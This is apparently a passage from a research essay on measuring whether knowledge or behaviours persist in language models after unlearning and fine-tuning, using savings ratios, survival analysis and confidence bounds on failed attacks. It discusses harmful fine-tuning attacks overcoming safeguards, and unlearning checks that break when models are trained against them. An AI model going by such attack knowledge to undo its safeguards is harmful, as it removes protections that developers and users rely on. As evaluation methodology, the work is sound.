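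Suppose an unlearned model regains a set of facts in 50 steps. If a control model needs 2,000 steps to learn them, the savings are 1 − 50/2,000, or 97.5%. If the control needs only 60 steps because the facts are easy to learn, the savings are 1 − 50/60, or about 17%.

The idea comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who used himself as his only subject. *Memory* (1885) describes how he learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, then relearned them after a delay. He calculated how much of the original learning time he had saved, leaving out the time spent on the recitations. He saved 58% after 19 minutes, 33.7% after a day and about a fifth after a month. The method can reveal something left over from the first learning even when a person can no longer recite the list.

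Ebbinghaus compared relearning with his own first learning, so he did not need a second person as a control. This comparison is harder with a language model, because nobody records how many steps of pretraining it took to learn a particular fact, and the model knew much less then than it does when it relearns the fact. People also get better at learning syllables with practice, which is why Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before starting his experiments, according to *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2023). For models, a more direct solution is to use a control that has had all the same training except the part in question.

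Murre and Chessa also prove that if memory strength grows in proportion to learning time, savings do not depend on the level of performance that counts as having learned. Without that proportionality, it is unclear whether savings of 40% mean twice as much retained memory as savings of 20%. Very strict criteria can also make the results unreliable, which is a reason to require 50% or 80% correct instead of 100%. For models, researchers can calculate savings at several levels of accuracy to check whether they are similar enough to summarise with one number.

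### Savings in trained networks

Researchers can also test the choice of control on models. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language, then switched them abruptly to another to simulate international adoption. The models soon lost the first language. When the researchers tested how much of that language the models' sound-processing part could still convey, accuracy fell to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% when they shuffled the sound input.

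The researchers then retrained the models on the first language until they reached 70% accuracy. The models needed 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on the second language. They needed 12.8% fewer than models that had started with a third language, a stricter control because those models had also learned one language and switched to another. Most of the advantage therefore came from the lost language rather than from having learned an extra language. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model never trained on the lost language reduced the advantage the most, which suggests that much of the trace was in those layers.

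Zhou used an even closer control for single facts. Zhou trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". The control copy was trained on separate sentences about Myrorak and zoridium that never linked the two. Zhou then trained both copies on the same new facts until the first had partly forgotten the old ones.

Learning a fact took about 0.69 fewer steps if the model had learned it before. Facts that the model had never seen in any form took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 steps, so the saving was about 18% of the steps needed for an unseen fact. Because this percentage is relative to unseen facts, it isn't exactly the savings ratio defined above. It is also imprecise, because the saving was less than one step and Zhou had to interpolate between measurements at two and four steps. The model that had learned the facts had only partly forgotten them, so it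 also started with an advantage, but it still learned faster after Zhou adjusted for this.

A third version of the model had learned a wrong answer to the same question. It needed slightly more training than the control, with savings of −5%, although the difference might be due to chance. Savings can be negative when an old answer interferes with a new one or when the model is damaged. Zhou found one training recipe that brought the models' answers almost level, but excluded it because it raised their perplexity to about 1,900.

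Looking inside a model may reveal traces of unlearned information without retraining the model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 public models that had supposedly unlearned facts about invented authors. When a model did not name the author in its answer, they checked whether its middle layers still contained signs of the name. In 85% of the models, such signs were more common than in a reference model that had never trained on those authors, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant.

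Models with more of these signs recovered faster under retraining, counting only recovery beyond that of the reference model given the same retraining. But the signs did not predict which facts would come back. Models trained directly to reduce the signs scored better on the measure but then recovered more of the knowledge. The measure is therefore useful for checking models, but it may stop working if developers train models to score well on it.

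### When nothing changes within the budget

Some experiments end before the behaviour changes. Researchers then know that changing it would take more fine-tuning than they did, but not how much more. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still well when a study closes. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) calls these observations right-censored, meaning that the event, if it happens at all, comes after follow-up ends.

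Suppose five training runs have a limit of 1,000 steps. Three remove a behaviour after 200, 400 and 700 steps, and two reach the limit without removing it. Ignoring the two failures gives an average of 433 steps. Counting them as 1,000 gives 660, which is still too low because those runs would have needed more than 1,000 steps. The median is safe to report because it is 700 however many steps the two unfinished runs would have needed.

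The Kaplan–Meier method can estimate the median even if runs stop at different points. At each step where a run succeeds, the method calculates the share of runs still under way that did not succeed at that step. Multiplying these shares up to any given step gives the estimated proportion of behaviours that survive to that step. Zhou used this method to find the median number of steps for unseen facts.

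The method assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how soon it would have succeeded. Researchers who stop runs because success looks unlikely break this assumption, and will underestimate how much fine-tuning is needed to change the behaviour. It is clearer to report runs that end because the model has collapsed as a separate outcome.

Zephyr with VAA is an example of a censored result. The attack had not raised harmfulness above 0.069 by step 3,375, so raising it to 0.1, for example, would take more than 3,375 steps with that attack at those three learning rates. This lower bound applies only to the methods tried, and other methods may need far fewer steps.

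Researchers can also check whether they stopped too early. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from research on misleading inputs to image classifiers to double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original number of steps was too small to support a claim of resistance.

### Twenty failures in a row

A similar limit applies to the number of methods. Suppose that 20 independent attempts to change a behaviour all fail. If each had the same probability p of succeeding, the chance of 20 failures would be (1 − p)²⁰. The highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

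(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the general formula, 1 − α^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against inferring from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

Twenty failures are therefore consistent with a success rate as high as about 14%. At that rate, another 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Reducing the upper limit to 1% would take 299 attempts without a success.

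The calculation generously assumes that the attempts are independent and come from the same pool. Twenty runs of one method with different seeds amount to one attempt at finding a method, and twenty variations on gradient ascent may all fail for the same reason. The 14% limit also applies only to further methods chosen in the same way. It does not apply to a method that someone designs after studying the failures, to avoid their common weakness.

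### What persistence supports

The following table lists conclusions that people might draw after a behaviour has survived training or returned after it.

| Conclusion | Verdict | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training will also leave the behaviour in place | Usually justified | The same model, similar data and no larger dose, with results from several seeds |
| One behaviour is more persistent than another | Justified at the dose tested | An equal dose, and training that opposes both behaviours equally |
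| Changing the behaviour costs at least a certain amount | Justified for the methods tried | Well-tuned attempts, a stated ability floor and correct treatment of censored runs |
| A trace of the earlier behaviour remains | Justified if the return exceeds that of a control | A control model, or facts that reveal nothing about one another |
| Other models will resist in the same way | Weak | Tests on several pretraining runs, sizes and kinds of model |
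| No method will work | Not justified by persistence alone | A proof that covers every allowed intervention |

A test of resistance to fine-tuning supports conclusions only about training that is similar in both kind and amount. Most of the safeguards that Zloczower and colleagues tested delayed the attack or made it more damaging, but running the same training for longer usually defeated them.

The result of an equal-dose comparison can also depend on which dose is used. In the flattery example, with 1,000 examples ordinary fine-tuning worked better than training on pairs, but with 10,000 it worked much worse. The ranking of two behaviours can reverse in the same way, so a comparison should cover several doses. The training data also has to oppose both behaviours equally, which it did not in Glass and colleagues' comparison of refusal and brevity.

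The VAA results show the risk of generalising from one model to others. On Zephyr, harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but on Qwen3 it reached 0.363 with the same safeguard, attack and learning rate. A study of Zephyr alone would have made the safeguard look much more reliable.

### What would justify "cannot"

There are at least three ways to prove that no method in a defined set can change a behaviour.

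One concerns capacity. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues train a LoRA adapter partly because it limits what an update can express. The adapter described earlier has 65,536 trainable numbers. If the computer stores each in 16 bits, the adapter has 1,048,576 bits and at most 2^1,048,576 possible states. There are 2^2,000,000 possible strings of two million bits. If each state makes the model reproduce one string, almost all the strings are impossible to produce with this adapter, whatever the training data, learning rate or seed.

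This is impossible for that adapter, but a larger adapter or full fine-tuning could store more. Few of the behaviours people worry about require memorising millions of random bits, and turning a refusal into an answer may take a very small change. To prove that an adapter cannot change a behaviour, someone would have to show that every way of changing the behaviour needs more capacity than the adapter has.

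Another kind of proof rests on missing information. Suppose that neither a model's weights, θ, nor the new training data, D, contain any information about the answer to a question, Y. Then no training procedure F that uses only these can produce a model that contains it:

if I(θ, D; Y) = 0, then I(F(θ, D); Y) = 0

For example, if someone picks a random six-digit code and keeps it secret, no amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text will teach a model to guess it more than once in a million tries on average, even with a better learning rate or a larger computer.

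Developers try to approach this situation by filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining data. But a filtered model still has other biological knowledge, from which it may be able to derive some of the missing facts, and an attacker can add relevant papers to the training data. In either case, the proof would no longer apply. The proof also concerns only adding knowledge, so it does not show that a developer cannot remove a bias or habit that a model already has.

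For removal, the change might contradict the ability floor. In the example of Camila Flores's family, suppose the floor requires a model to state that her husband is Xavier and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and to draw the expected conclusion whenever a user asks. Then no intervention can meet the floor and also make the model unable to name Camila's child. Relaxing the floor would make the removal possible.

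Ji and colleagues' theorem about elasticity sets no limit on how far fine-tuning can change a behaviour, so it is not a proof of any of these kinds.

### A long record of failure

It may seem unreasonable to demand a proof that a behaviour cannot be changed, since people rarely have proofs in practical matters. If many capable teams had tried very different methods for years without success, their failures would be some evidence that it cannot be changed.

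They would have learned something, and simple probability shows how much. Suppose that someone begins by thinking it equally likely that no method works and that some methods do. How far 20 independent failures should change this opinion depends on how common working methods would be if they existed:

| If some methods work, the share that do | Chance of 20 failures | Probability afterwards that none works |
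|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 36% | 74% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% |
| None of the kind tried, but some of another kind | 100% | 50% |

The failures are strong evidence that working methods are not common, weak evidence that rare ones don't exist, and no evidence against methods of a kind that nobody has tried. Variety therefore matters more than the number of attempts, since a thousand more runs of the same kind would leave the last row at 50%.

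*Missing data as data* similarly argues that a survey finding no burglaries is stronger evidence that there were none when 99% of a city's residents have answered than when 10% have. Researchers can sometimes get close to that coverage by testing every intervention in a small set, such as one training method with every combination of five learning rates and four budgets. If all of them fail, the researchers can say with some confidence that nothing in the set works. But there is no list of all possible training methods, so nobody can tell what share of them a record of failures covers.

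How hard people have tried also matters. A record of failed attempts is more persuasive if it includes attempts by people who would gain from success, understood why earlier methods failed and had enough computing power to act on that understanding. For unwanted behaviours, the record should include training on the prompts that trigger them, retraining from fresh weights, and pretraining on different data. If all of these failed with a stated amount of resources, a developer could reasonably plan on the behaviour staying. The developer would still be relying on a judgement about known methods, and a single method that worked with few resources would overturn it.
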